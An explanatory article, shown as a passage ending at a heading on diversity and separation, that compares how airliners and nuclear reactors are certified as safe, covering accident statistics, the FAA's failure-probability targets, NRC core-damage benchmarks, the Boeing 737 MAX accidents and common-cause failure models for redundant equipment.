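# Can Nuclear Reactors Be Made Safe the Way Airliners Were? The Comparison and Its Limits

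## The argument that reactors can be made as safe as airliners

Nuclear power and commercial jet travel both took shape in the 1950s. Both depend on complicated machines that can do great harm when they fail badly, and in both industries a government agency has to approve a design before anyone may use it. Flying in a large passenger aircraft has since become extremely safe. Nuclear power has had few serious accidents, but those at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 did lasting damage to public confidence. Engineers, regulators and supporters of nuclear power therefore often ask whether the methods that made airliners safe would do the same for reactors.

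A jetliner carries up to several hundred people in a thin pressurised tube some ten kilometres up. If something fails, it cannot stop for repairs and has to keep flying with whatever still works until it reaches a runway. The worst outcome is the loss of the aircraft and most people on board. People outside the aircraft are a small share of the victims. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives 1,115 deaths aboard large commercial jets and 66 outside them for the ten years to 2025.

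A power reactor splits uranium atoms inside sealed metal rods, and a coolant, usually water, carries off the heat to make steam for a turbine. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive products of fission keep decaying and at first give off several per cent of the reactor's full thermal power. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and melts. Engineers call this core damage, and it is the failure they most want to prevent, because radioactive material may then escape and reach people nearby.

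In November 1979, seven months after the accident at Three Mile Island, Willis Hawkins, a senior vice president at the aircraft maker Lockheed, compared reactors to aircraft in flight. In a talk included in the National Academy of Engineering's *Nuclear Power Reliability and Safety in Comparison to Other Major Technological Systems* (1980), he said that operators can shut down some elements of a nuclear plant but not others, so part of a reactor "has to keep flying, too". He did not claim to know the nuclear industry, but he was convinced that if the two industries pooled their knowledge, the country could safely have all the nuclear power it needed.

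In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates reactors. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, points out that both agencies express safety mainly as how unlikely the worst failure is, and say much less about how bad it would be. He adds that a meltdown does far more harm than a crash, but there are so many more jetliners than reactors that each machine needs roughly the same reliability per hour.

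Engineers in both industries begin with failure modes, the particular ways a part or system can stop doing its job. A valve can stick open, a crack can grow through a fan blade, or a pump can lose its power supply. Much of safety engineering consists of finding the failure modes that could lead to the worst outcomes, then removing them or designing the machine to withstand them.

Airlines measure their experience in flights and flight-hours, while nuclear operators use reactor-years, each equal to one reactor operating for one year. By Downer's figure, the world had roughly 400 working reactors in 2011. A fleet of that size running without a break would add 400 reactor-years annually, or about 3.5 million hours. The large jets in Boeing's count flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, on 33.1 million flights.

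### What aviation achieved

In 1959, the year that usually marks the start of the jet age, commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures. By 1969 the rate was below five. *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, Linda Werfelman's article for the Flight Safety Foundation, cites Boeing's data for both figures. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) reported in March 2026 that airlines had one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, or about 0.18 per million. In 2012–2016 they had one for every 3.5 million.

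A fall from 35 to 0.18 is a nearly two-hundredfold improvement, but the factor depends a good deal on the starting year. Few jets flew in 1959, so a handful of crashes produced a very high rate. Measured from 1969, the improvement is less than thirtyfold. The two figures also cover different aircraft. Boeing counts only jets, while IATA includes turboprops (propeller aircraft with turbine engines), whose overall accident rate in 2021–2025 was nearly four times that of jets. The improvement for jets alone is therefore probably larger.

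Neither Boeing nor Airbus publishes a rate for 2021–2025. The nearest figures in Boeing's summary and in Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* cover other periods, and each organisation has its own rules about what to count.

| | IATA | Boeing | Airbus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Jets and turboprops of at least 5,700 kg | Jets over 27,216 kg, except Soviet, post-Soviet and Chinese models | Jets for more than 40 passengers, nearly all Western models |
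| Flights in 2025 | 38.7 million | 33.1 million | 35.2 million |
| Fatal accidents in 2025 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Deaths on board in 2025 | 394 | 67 | 67 |
| Fatal accident rate | One per 5.6 million flights, 2021–2025 | 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in the decade before | 0.09 per million flights in 2025 |

Most of the gap in deaths comes from one crash. Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, lost engine thrust shortly after takeoff in June 2025, and 260 people died, 241 of them on board. IATA counts the crash, but both manufacturers leave it out because investigators had not yet settled on a cause when they published. Boeing counts three fatal accidents, or 0.09 per million departures, the same rate as Airbus reports. Adding the Air India crash would raise Boeing's rate to about 0.12. Under any of these rules, a fatal accident happens on one flight in several million.

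Much of the gain came from work on one kind of accident at a time. Airbus sorts jets into four generations by their cockpit technology. The third, from 1980, brought navigation displays and systems that warn of rising ground. The rate of accidents in which a crew flies a working aircraft into terrain was 87% lower than in the second generation. The fourth, from 1988, brought computers that keep the pilot's commands within safe limits, and in-flight loss of control was 91% less frequent than in the third. Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft make 79% of fourth-generation flights, and newer aircraft may tend to go to better-run airlines. Those two things are unlikely to explain differences this large.

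The aircraft is only part of the explanation. From 2021 to 2025, according to IATA, the jets of African airlines had 5.37 accidents of all kinds per million flights and those of North Asian airlines had 0.14, although airlines in both regions fly many of the same models. The African figure is rough because it rests on about three accidents a year, but a gap that wide must be partly due to differences in airlines, airports and national oversight.

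All the main failure modes still occur. Boeing lists 31 fatal accidents for 2016–2025 and assigns each to one principal category. In six, the crew lost control in flight. Another six were takeoffs or landings in which the aircraft left the runway, missed it or struck it abnormally. Five began with the failure of a system or component, and three were collisions on a runway with a vehicle, a person or another aircraft. Two happened during ground handling. The other nine each fall into a different category, including icing, fuel, bird strikes and flight into terrain.

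The accidents of 2025 were just as varied. In January a regional jet approaching Washington collided with a US Army helicopter, killing 67 people. In October a Boeing 747 freighter veered off the runway at Hong Kong and killed two people in a ground vehicle. In November the left engine of a 34-year-old MD-11 freighter came off the wing during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, and 14 people died. IATA recorded no loss-of-control accidents that year, for only the second time, but it did record the crash of a turboprop that flew into terrain, killing 48 people. Engineers knew about all of these failure modes decades ago, but each now occurs only a few times a decade, among more than 30 million flights a year.

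### The argument, step by step

Downer describes a forum on nuclear energy and climate change where a manager involved in Chinese infrastructure said, with some confidence, that the practices that had made air travel safe would also work for reactors. The manager said the public would come to see this in time.

1. Jetliners and reactors pose the same kind of problem. Each is a complex machine whose worst failure is tolerable only if it is extremely rare, and its makers have to show that it will be rare before the machine enters service.
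2. Aviation became safe through certification (a regulator's approval of the design against set requirements), through redundancy (having more elements than the task needs, so that one can fail without the system failing) and through learning from the accidents and faults of its fleet.
3. Manufacturers build aircraft in large numbers to one design, so a correction that they work out for one aircraft serves all the others.
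4. These methods are general. Nothing in them depends on wings or jet engines.
5. Therefore reactors that companies designed, licensed and built in this way would be as safe as airliners.

The accident figures establish that aviation became safe, but not why. The second premise is about the causes, which are harder to prove. The conclusion probably depends most on the fourth premise. Somebody could accept the first three and still reject the conclusion by arguing that the methods work only for an industry with thousands of similar machines and millions of flights to learn from. The conclusion also needs a measure of "as safe", because a reactor could fail as rarely as a jetliner and still be more dangerous if one failure does enough harm.

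### Who draws the comparison, and for what purpose

Most people who make the argument today want reactors that are quicker to license and cheaper to build. They usually assume safety would stay the same or improve.

*Aviation Licensing and Lifetime Management*, a study of the aviation model from the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade association, credits international standardisation and common approval procedures with a major part in the fall of aviation's accident rate. The association's working group on Cooperation in Reactor Design Evaluation and Licensing (CORDEL) wrote the paper. CORDEL wants suppliers to be able to sell one standard reactor design in many countries. Each national regulator now carries out its own full review and may require its own changes. In a later study, summarised in World Nuclear News' *Lessons from transport for reactor design harmonisation*,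 CORDEL argues that this adds cost and leaves the supplier with several versions of the same reactor. That study takes the shipping of radioactive material as its model.

William Magwood, a former NRC commissioner, heads the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body within the OECD. The NEA's *Harmonising the Nuclear Licensing Process for Emerging Technologies* (2022) presents the Chicago Convention as an example for reactor licensing. Under this 1944 aviation treaty, which now has 193 member countries, states recognise one another's airworthiness certificates. In his own remarks in the document, Magwood says that the nuclear sector is still in the 1950s in international harmonisation and that this is its most difficult challenge, but he doesn't mention aircraft. His larger concern is growth. In a May 2026 lecture, reported in Nuclear News' *NEA head gives talk about growing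 global interest in nuclear energy* (2026), he discussed what it would take to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050 and pointed to the industry's bad record of cost overruns.

Jack Devanney, a writer who campaigns for nuclear power, would replace the NRC with an agency modeled on the FAA. The new agency would test full-scale prototypes against fixed pass-or-fail criteria and then approve the design and the factory, leaving individual plants to local government. But he says he is no fan of the FAA and doubts that it has had much effect on the safety of flying, and he wants Congress to mandate that nuclear power be no safer than other sources of electricity. He would copy aviation's licensing procedure, but he rejects much of the argument's second premise and has little interest in its conclusion.

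Others focus on manufacturing. The industry slogan "airplanes, not airports" means that nuclear companies should make reactors repeatedly in factories instead of building each one as a separate construction project. Energy Central discusses the slogan and expresses some doubt that it is so simple. The Breakthrough Institute's *Wide-Body Aircraft* argues that reactors would have to be much smaller to benefit from large production numbers as aircraft do, because aircraft makers need to sell thousands of aircraft before they see a return on their investment.

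Downer is the comparison's main critic. He accepts that reactors and jetliners pose similar problems, and that jetliners have proved about as reliable as regulators predicted, but he denies the fourth premise. He attributes aviation's success to long service with a design that changes very little, and argues that the world has too few reactors, of too many kinds, to repeat it. He concludes that nobody can know a reactor's reliability in advance the way regulators know a jetliner's, and that reactors are likely to be less reliable than official assessments predict. He cites estimates that put the historical rate at one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years. He thinks governments should examine and plan for the consequences of a meltdown, and may want to reconsider whether nuclear energy is viable at all.

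## What certification demands of an aircraft and of a reactor

Aircraft engineers take the worst failures one at a time and try to persuade a regulator that each will be very rare. Reactor engineers start from a list of accidents that the plant has to survive, then estimate the plant's overall risk. Both methods produce very small numbers, which people often compare without noticing that they measure different things.

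### Assessing an aircraft system

Most systems on a large aircraft, from the hydraulics to the flight computers, fall under one short US regulation, section 25.1309. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one way to comply with it, though applicants may propose others.

Engineers start by listing each system's functions, such as slowing the aircraft on the runway or showing the pilots their airspeed. For each function, they ask what would happen if the system stopped performing it, performed it at the wrong moment, or gave a false result without warning. Each answer describes a failure condition, which is a state of the aircraft and its effects on people. The phase of flight matters because losing an engine just after takeoff is worse than losing it in cruise.

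Engineers then put each failure condition into one of five classes. The worse the effects, the rarer the condition has to be.

| Class | Effects | How rare it must be | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | May happen to every aircraft during its life | About 10⁻³ or less |
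| Major | Much smaller margins, much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Unlikely for any one aircraft, but may happen several times across a fleet | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | May happen a few times in the life of the whole fleet | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Not expected in the life of the whole fleet | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

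The limit for a catastrophic failure condition is one in a billion. The FAA treats its limits as orders of magnitude, and may accept a result up to three times higher for such a condition.

The class also determines how closely engineers must examine a condition. For a minor condition, they usually need only review the design and its installation. For a major one, they can often cite the good record of a similar system on other aircraft. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally require a detailed analysis with calculated probabilities.

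Engineers do that analysis in two directions. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they take each component, ask how it can fail, and follow the effects upward to the whole aircraft. They cannot do this for every element of a modern microchip, so they often analyse a unit's functions instead of its parts, and make pessimistic assumptions to compensate. In a fault tree, they start from the failure condition and work down to all the combinations of failures that could cause it.

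A fault tree gives a sensible answer only if the failures in it are independent, so engineers also look for common causes of failure. They check the aircraft zone by zone for faults in one system that could damage its neighbours. They also consider outside events such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or lightning, and mistakes in specification, manufacture or maintenance that could disable several units together.

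Failure rates are little help in assessing errors in software or in the design itself, and engineers cannot test every state of a complex system. The FAA instead accepts evidence that the maker followed a disciplined development process, which must be stricter where an error could do more harm.

Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition, however unlikely that failure is. Applicants must assume that any one component can fail on any flight. They must also count multiple failures as one unless they can show that the failures are independent. The FAA allows an exception when any experienced person would agree that a failure could not happen, but applicants may not use a probability calculation to argue this.

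The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), a proposal to revise the regulation, says that the agency wrote the ban into section 25.1309 in 1965 and removed it by mistake in 1970. The same principle still appeared in FAA guidance and in separate rules for flight controls and, from 1977, engine installations. The FAA restored the ban to section 25.1309 in 2024.

### Where one in a billion comes from

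The 10⁻⁹ figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators derived it in three steps, which the FAA recounts in its guidance:

1. Severe accidents were happening about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶.
2. Roughly a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. Accidents from this source should therefore be no more frequent than 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.
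3. Checking the total for a whole aircraft was impractical. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is 10⁻⁹.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has not changed the value since. The value was a rough estimate even then. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each at its limit, would have three times the intended risk. Flying has also become much safer. By Boeing's count, large jets had three fatal accidents in 78.3 million flight hours in 2025, or about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If regulators repeated the three steps from that rate, they would get about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour.

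The FAA says it keeps these numbers because aircraft that meet them, and that also meet the requirement to survive single failures, have proved acceptably safe, and that the numbers are not goals for the accident rate. Accident records support this. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, the jets in Boeing's count would have had about eight catastrophic system failures in 2025 alone. Boeing lists only five fatal accidents in ten years that began with the failure of a system or component. Some accidents in its other categories also involved a faulty system, but far too few to account for the difference.

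Aircraft are therefore much safer than the target requires, and the target cannot be the main reason they are so safe. Part of the difference probably comes from the ban on catastrophic single failures, pessimistic assumptions in the analysis, and corrections that manufacturers make after an aircraft enters service. The FAA also says a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

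### A fault tree with a hidden failure

A thrust reverser redirects an engine's exhaust forward to slow the aircraft after landing. If it opens in flight, the aircraft may become uncontrollable. This example uses a simple reverser that can open in flight in two ways. A valve can open wrongly when the safety lock is already broken, or the control unit can send a false command when the sensor that should block it has also failed. The parts are illustrative, but the rates and times come from a worked example in the FAA's guidance, which assumes flights of 2.5 hours.

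| Failure | Rate per hour | Time exposed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve opens wrongly | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 hours | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Lock is broken and nobody knows | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 hours | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| Control unit sends a false command | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Blocking sensor fails | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 hours | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Engineers multiply the probabilities of independent failures that must occur together, and add the results for alternative routes to the same outcome. The valve and lock together give 1 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. The false command and failed sensor give 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. The total is 1.125 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, and dividing by 2.5 hours gives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. That is less than half the limit, and each route requires more than one failure.

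The lock is still a problem. It has a much longer exposure time than the other parts because mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, and nothing in the cockpit shows that it has broken. Just before a check, about four aircraft in a thousand would be flying with a broken lock, and on each of them a single valve failure would cause a disaster. The average risk over all flights looks low because most aircraft have working locks.

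A failure that nobody detects when it happens is a latent failure. Until recently, US rules allowed the FAA to certify an aircraft in which a latent failure and one more failure could be catastrophic, as long as the average risk was low enough. The agency tightened this in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect on 26 September 2024. Applicants now have to eliminate dangerous latent failures where this is practical, and otherwise keep the time they can stay hidden as short as possible. If two failures could together be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, applicants must also show that:

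- it would be impractical to make the system more tolerant of faults
- once the latent failure has occurred, the chance of a further failure that completes the catastrophe is no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour
- the probability of the latent failure is no more than one in a thousand

The imaginary reverser fails the last test because its lock has a failure probability of four in a thousand. Mechanics could solve this by checking the lock every 250 hours, which would lower the probability to one in a thousand. The FAA would prefer a monitor that alerts the crew when the lock breaks. The 10⁻⁹ target also applies, so a design cannot be at both numerical limits, because one in a thousand multiplied by 10⁻⁵ is 10⁻⁸, ten times too high.

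Two accidents prompted much of this work. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a thrust reverser's control valve. A short circuit then opened the reverser in flight, and 223 people died. In 1994 USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737, crashed near Pittsburgh. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought a rudder malfunction had probably started the loss of control. According to the FAA, both investigations showed the danger of a latent failure followed by one more failure.

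A third accident, in January 2000, influenced the maintenance rules. An MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California after a screw mechanism in its tail failed. The mechanism had worn out because mechanics had not lubricated it enough. Manufacturers must now list as mandatory the inspections that their safety analysis depends on.

The rule took effect 33 years after the Lauda Air crash, but the FAA had already applied most of the new criteria to individual designs for about 15 years, and European regulators had adopted their own in 2020. The FAA had proposed a stricter rule, with a one-in-a-thousand limit for almost every significant latent failure. After the avionics maker Garmin objected that this could be burdensome, and several regulators asked for a closer match with Europe, the agency kept the binding limit only for pairs of failures.

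### Breaking wings and engines

For the wings, engineers work with the limit load, the greatest load they expect the structure to meet in service, rather than calculating a failure probability in the same way. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Strength and deformation* (2010) requires the structure to carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending, and 1.5 times that load for at least three seconds without failing.

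Manufacturers usually demonstrate this on a real airframe by pulling the wings upward with hydraulic jacks. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 until they broke, at 1.54 times the limit load. An Airbus A380 wing broke just short of 1.5 times the limit load in 2006. The calculations had been only a few per cent out, but Airbus had to strengthen the design to meet the standard.

A wing that survives one enormous load can still crack after thousands of ordinary flights, so manufacturers put another airframe in a rig and repeat the loads of takeoff, cabin pressure, gusts and landing, often for at least twice as many flights as they expect an aircraft to make. They learn where cracks begin and how fast they grow, then set inspection intervals that should let airlines find a crack while the structure can still carry its loads.

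Engine makers have to show that an engine can lose a fan blade safely. They run it at maximum speed and cut through a blade near its root, usually with an explosive charge. The casing has to contain the damage, and the engine must not catch fire or tear away from its mounts for at least 15 seconds, unless it shuts itself down sooner.

No practical engine casing could contain a burst disc, the heavy part to which the blades attach. Engine makers therefore control the disc's material closely and retire each disc after a fixed number of flights. Aircraft designers also route critical systems so that fragments are unlikely to cut all of them. The FAA covers burst engine rotors under rules other than section 25.1309. Even in aviation, some single failures could destroy the aircraft, and engineers rely on preventing them.

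Nobody tests a full-size power reactor to destruction in this way. Builders pressurise the finished reactor vessel and containment building beyond their design pressures, but for severe accidents they depend on calculations and smaller experiments. Between 1978 and 1985, researchers at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility in Idaho repeatedly cut off normal cooling to a real nuclear core, but the reactor had less than a fiftieth of the thermal power of a large commercial one.

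### What a reactor designer has to show

Nuclear engineers organise protection in several layers, an approach called defence in depth, so that no single layer has to be perfect. The physical layers begin with the fuel itself, a ceramic that holds most of the radioactive material. Metal tubes surround the fuel, a thick steel vessel encloses the tubes, and in most designs a strong containment building surrounds the vessel.

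The International Atomic Energy Agency describes five levels of defence. Reactor designers try to prevent faults, provide controls that correct small disturbances, and add safety systems for the accidents they foresee. They also plan for a damaged core, and local authorities prepare to protect people if radioactive material escapes. Aircraft designers do much the same at the first three levels but can do far less at the last two. Strong seats and emergency exits save many lives, but an airliner has nothing comparable to a containment building.

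Designers size the safety systems by analysing a set of design-basis accidents. They assume each one happens and show that the plant can cope. One standard case for water-cooled reactors is a complete break in the largest coolant pipe, with water pouring from both ends. US rules for existing reactor types have long required the emergency cooling system to keep the fuel's metal tubes below about 1,200°C in this accident. Hotter tubes react quickly with steam, which makes them brittle and produces hydrogen. Other cases include a broken steam line and the sudden ejection of a control rod.

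Under the single-failure criterion, designers also assume that one component in the safety system fails during the accident, and they choose the one whose loss would do the most damage. If the pipe breaks, the grid fails and one of two emergency diesel generators doesn't start, the other generator and its pumps still have to cool the core. US regulators adopted the criterion in 1971. Like the FAA, they count several failures from one cause as a single failure.

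In this respect reactor designers face the tougher requirement. An aircraft designer assumes that one component fails in an otherwise working aircraft, while a reactor designer assumes that a serious accident is already under way and that one component of the equipment meant to control it also fails.

However, the method depends on how complete the list of accidents is. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the leak came from a relief valve that stuck open, not from a broken large pipe. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. The safety equipment could have handled the leak if the operators had left it running.

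Analysts try to cover such combinations with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, then trace what happens as each safety system works or fails. They use fault trees to estimate the chance that a system fails. The first large US assessment, the *Reactor Safety Study*, appeared in 1975.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a plant loses grid power once in 30 years, both diesel generators fail in one of every thousand such losses, and workers then fail to restore power in time in one of every ten of those cases. Multiplying these gives a frequency of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for this sequence. A real assessment contains thousands of sequences, including some that begin with fires, floods or earthquakes, and analysts add their frequencies to get the core damage frequency. They can then estimate how often radioactive material would escape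 and how many people it would harm.

The safety goals the NRC set in 1986 address the risk to people living near a nuclear plant. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes. Because these goals are hard to apply directly, the NRC also uses simpler benchmarks. For new large reactors, the frequency of core damage should be below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and the frequency of a large release of radioactive material should be below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year.

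These are benchmarks, and a plant can have a higher calculated figure without breaking the law. Many older US plants received their licences before the NRC asked for a full probabilistic assessment. Their original safety case rested on design-basis accidents, and the probabilistic calculations came later as a check.

### Comparing the two targets

The aircraft target of 10⁻⁹ per hour can't be compared directly with the nuclear target for core damage frequency, mainly because the aircraft target applies to one failure condition and core damage frequency covers the whole plant. A year has 8,760 hours, so the nuclear target of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year equals about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is eleven times the aircraft figure, but the difference in scope means the ratio doesn't show that the nuclear target is looser.

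The better comparison for the nuclear benchmark is the 10⁻⁷ per flight hour that British regulators allowed for all catastrophic system failures together. The benchmark is about nine times stricter than that limit and about a third of the actual fatal accident rate of large jets in 2025. These figures fit Downer's judgement that aircraft and reactors need broadly similar reliability per hour.

Even this comparison is rough, because core damage frequency can include earthquakes and operators' mistakes, while the 10⁻⁷ figure covers only an aircraft's systems. A catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft also kills people by definition, but a reactor can suffer core damage without seriously harming anyone outside, as happened at Three Mile Island. A large release could affect a whole region, and its benchmark is a hundred times lower than the one for core damage, at about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per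 hour.

If the world's roughly 400 reactors all exactly met the 10⁻⁴ benchmark, one of them would suffer core damage about every 25 years. At 10⁻⁶, a large release would happen about once every 2,500 years. A regulator could therefore find every plant acceptable and still expect core damage at one of them within most people's lifetimes.

The industries also treat human error differently. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability that a crew will make a mistake. Engineers instead judge whether pilots would recognise a problem and have a reasonable chance of dealing with it. If so, the engineers can assume in their analysis that the pilots succeed. Nuclear analysts do estimate the probability that operators will make mistakes, although the estimates are very uncertain.

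Reactor designers can also rely less on people early in an accident. European practice is generally to assume that operators do nothing useful for the first 30 minutes of a design-basis accident. Pilots may have only seconds to act, so a wrong assumption about them can undermine an aircraft's whole safety analysis.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an aircraft from the 1960s. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, and they tended to push the nose higher when it was already high. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the aircraft handle more like its predecessors. MCAS turned the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

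Boeing's engineers had to classify the severity of MCAS moving the tail when it shouldn't, and for normal flight they chose "major". They chose it because they assumed that pilots would react within about three seconds and treat the problem as a runaway tail motor, a familiar fault that pilots can stop with two switches. A major failure condition only has to be kept below a probability of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and the ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so Boeing could justify using one sensor.

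During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees in the original high-speed version to 2.5 degrees at low speed. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that, according to Indonesian investigators, the lower classification led Boeing not to try the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator or examine what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Those tests were the most likely to show that the assumption about pilots, which had justified the classification, was wrong.

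On 29 October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, while the pilots also faced stall, airspeed and altitude warnings. With the FAA's agreement, Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the pilots did not know it existed. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA responded with an emergency airworthiness directive, which required all operators of the aircraft to add instructions for a runaway tail motor to their manuals. That December, FAA analysts estimated that the uncorrected design could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

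Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its pilots did use the two switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail back by hand. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day. The FAA followed on 13 March, after most other regulators, and did not clear the aircraft to fly again until November 2020.

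Several inquiries traced the accidents to the safety assessment. According to AirlineRatings, the Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were incorrect and did not fit the "major" classification. They also found that MCAS was vulnerable because it depended on one sensor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the certification documents did not treat MCAS as one complete function, which made it hard for the FAA to see the system's full effect.

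The NTSB concentrated on the pilots' response. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that crews in both accidents did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. The board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) urged the FAA to correct this weakness. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *'A Gap'*, the board wanted safety assessments to consider what pilots are likely to do when several alarms sound together.

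Boeing had some warning. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic.

Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, told the Los Angeles Times that Indonesia's findings on the Lion Air crash confirmed that the Boeing Max's design was unsafe and the FAA's oversight inadequate (*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019). He did not expect the findings to delay the aircraft's return to service, because Boeing and the FAA had already changed how they were assessing it.

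The correction was fairly simple. The FAA's deputy administrator told a congressional hearing that MCAS would no longer operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it would activate only once unless the underlying problem had gone away (Shepardson, 2019). Boeing could have included both protections from the beginning, and a hazardous or catastrophic classification would have given it much more reason to do so.

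Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA says it must now require a system safety assessment for every significant change to an existing large-aircraft design. Engineers must consider how each change affects the whole aircraft and assume realistic pilot response times. Companies must give the FAA the data and assumptions behind each assessment and update the assessment when they make another significant change. The Act also gives the FAA more control over company employees who do certification work on its behalf, and requires manufacturers to disclose systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.

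The FAA says that section 25.1309 already required such assessments for every design change that affected a system. If so, the existing process should have caught the MCAS problem, and the main failure was in how Boeing and the FAA applied it. The agency's 2024 guidance is more explicit about pilots. Under it, engineers who rely on a crew's action should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, confirm difficult cases in simulators or flight tests where necessary, and determine what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. If the crew cannot reliably do what the analysis assumes, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

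## Redundancy and failures with a common cause

When Boeing corrected MCAS, it made the software compare two sensors instead of relying on one. Engineers in both industries use redundancy for almost anything they cannot make reliable enough on its own. An airliner has at least two engines and usually three hydraulic systems. A reactor has two or more sets of emergency cooling equipment, called trains, each normally with its own backup generator.

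Redundant elements keep a machine working after one of them fails. They also help the manufacturer convince a regulator that the machine is safe, because engineers can calculate the chance of losing every element from the failure rate of one. Both benefits depend on the elements failing for unrelated reasons. A common-cause failure occurs when one event or shared flaw disables several of them.

### Multiplying small probabilities

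In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann proposed a way to build dependable computers from vacuum tubes that often failed, which was to feed the same data to several identical machines and accept the majority's answer. Downer recounts in *When Failure is an Option* (2009) that engineers first used redundancy to design reliable systems, then realised they could also use it to demonstrate levels of reliability too high for laboratory tests to establish.

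Suppose a plant has two diesel generators and needs one. Each has a probability *p* of failing to start. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is:

P(both fail) = *p* × *p* = *p*²

With *p* = 10⁻³, the result is 10⁻⁶. Operators can check the first figure with a few thousand test starts, but checking the second would take millions, more than anyone could run, so they rely on the multiplication instead.

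In the mid-1970s Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, proposed a simple correction, the beta-factor model. It divides each generator's failures into those that affect it alone and a share, β, that strikes both:

P(both fail) = β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

If β is 5%, the shared failures contribute 0.05 × 10⁻³, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. The independent failures add about 9 × 10⁻⁷. The total is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times the result calculated by assuming independence.

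| Share of failures that strike every generator | Two generators, both fail | Three generators, all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

If generators failed independently, adding a third would make the system a thousand times more reliable. But if even a small share of failures (β) have a common cause, the third generator makes almost no difference. The owner of a plant with two identical generators will therefore usually gain more by reducing β than by buying another.

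In the model, finding one generator dead for an unknown reason raises the chance that the other is dead too from one in a thousand to about 5%. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, derive this result for larger groups of components. They work for RiskSpectrum, which sells risk assessment software to nuclear plants. Its program for monitoring a running plant raises the estimated risk when a failure might have a shared cause, and lowers it again after the related components pass tests.

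### Diversity, separation and isolation

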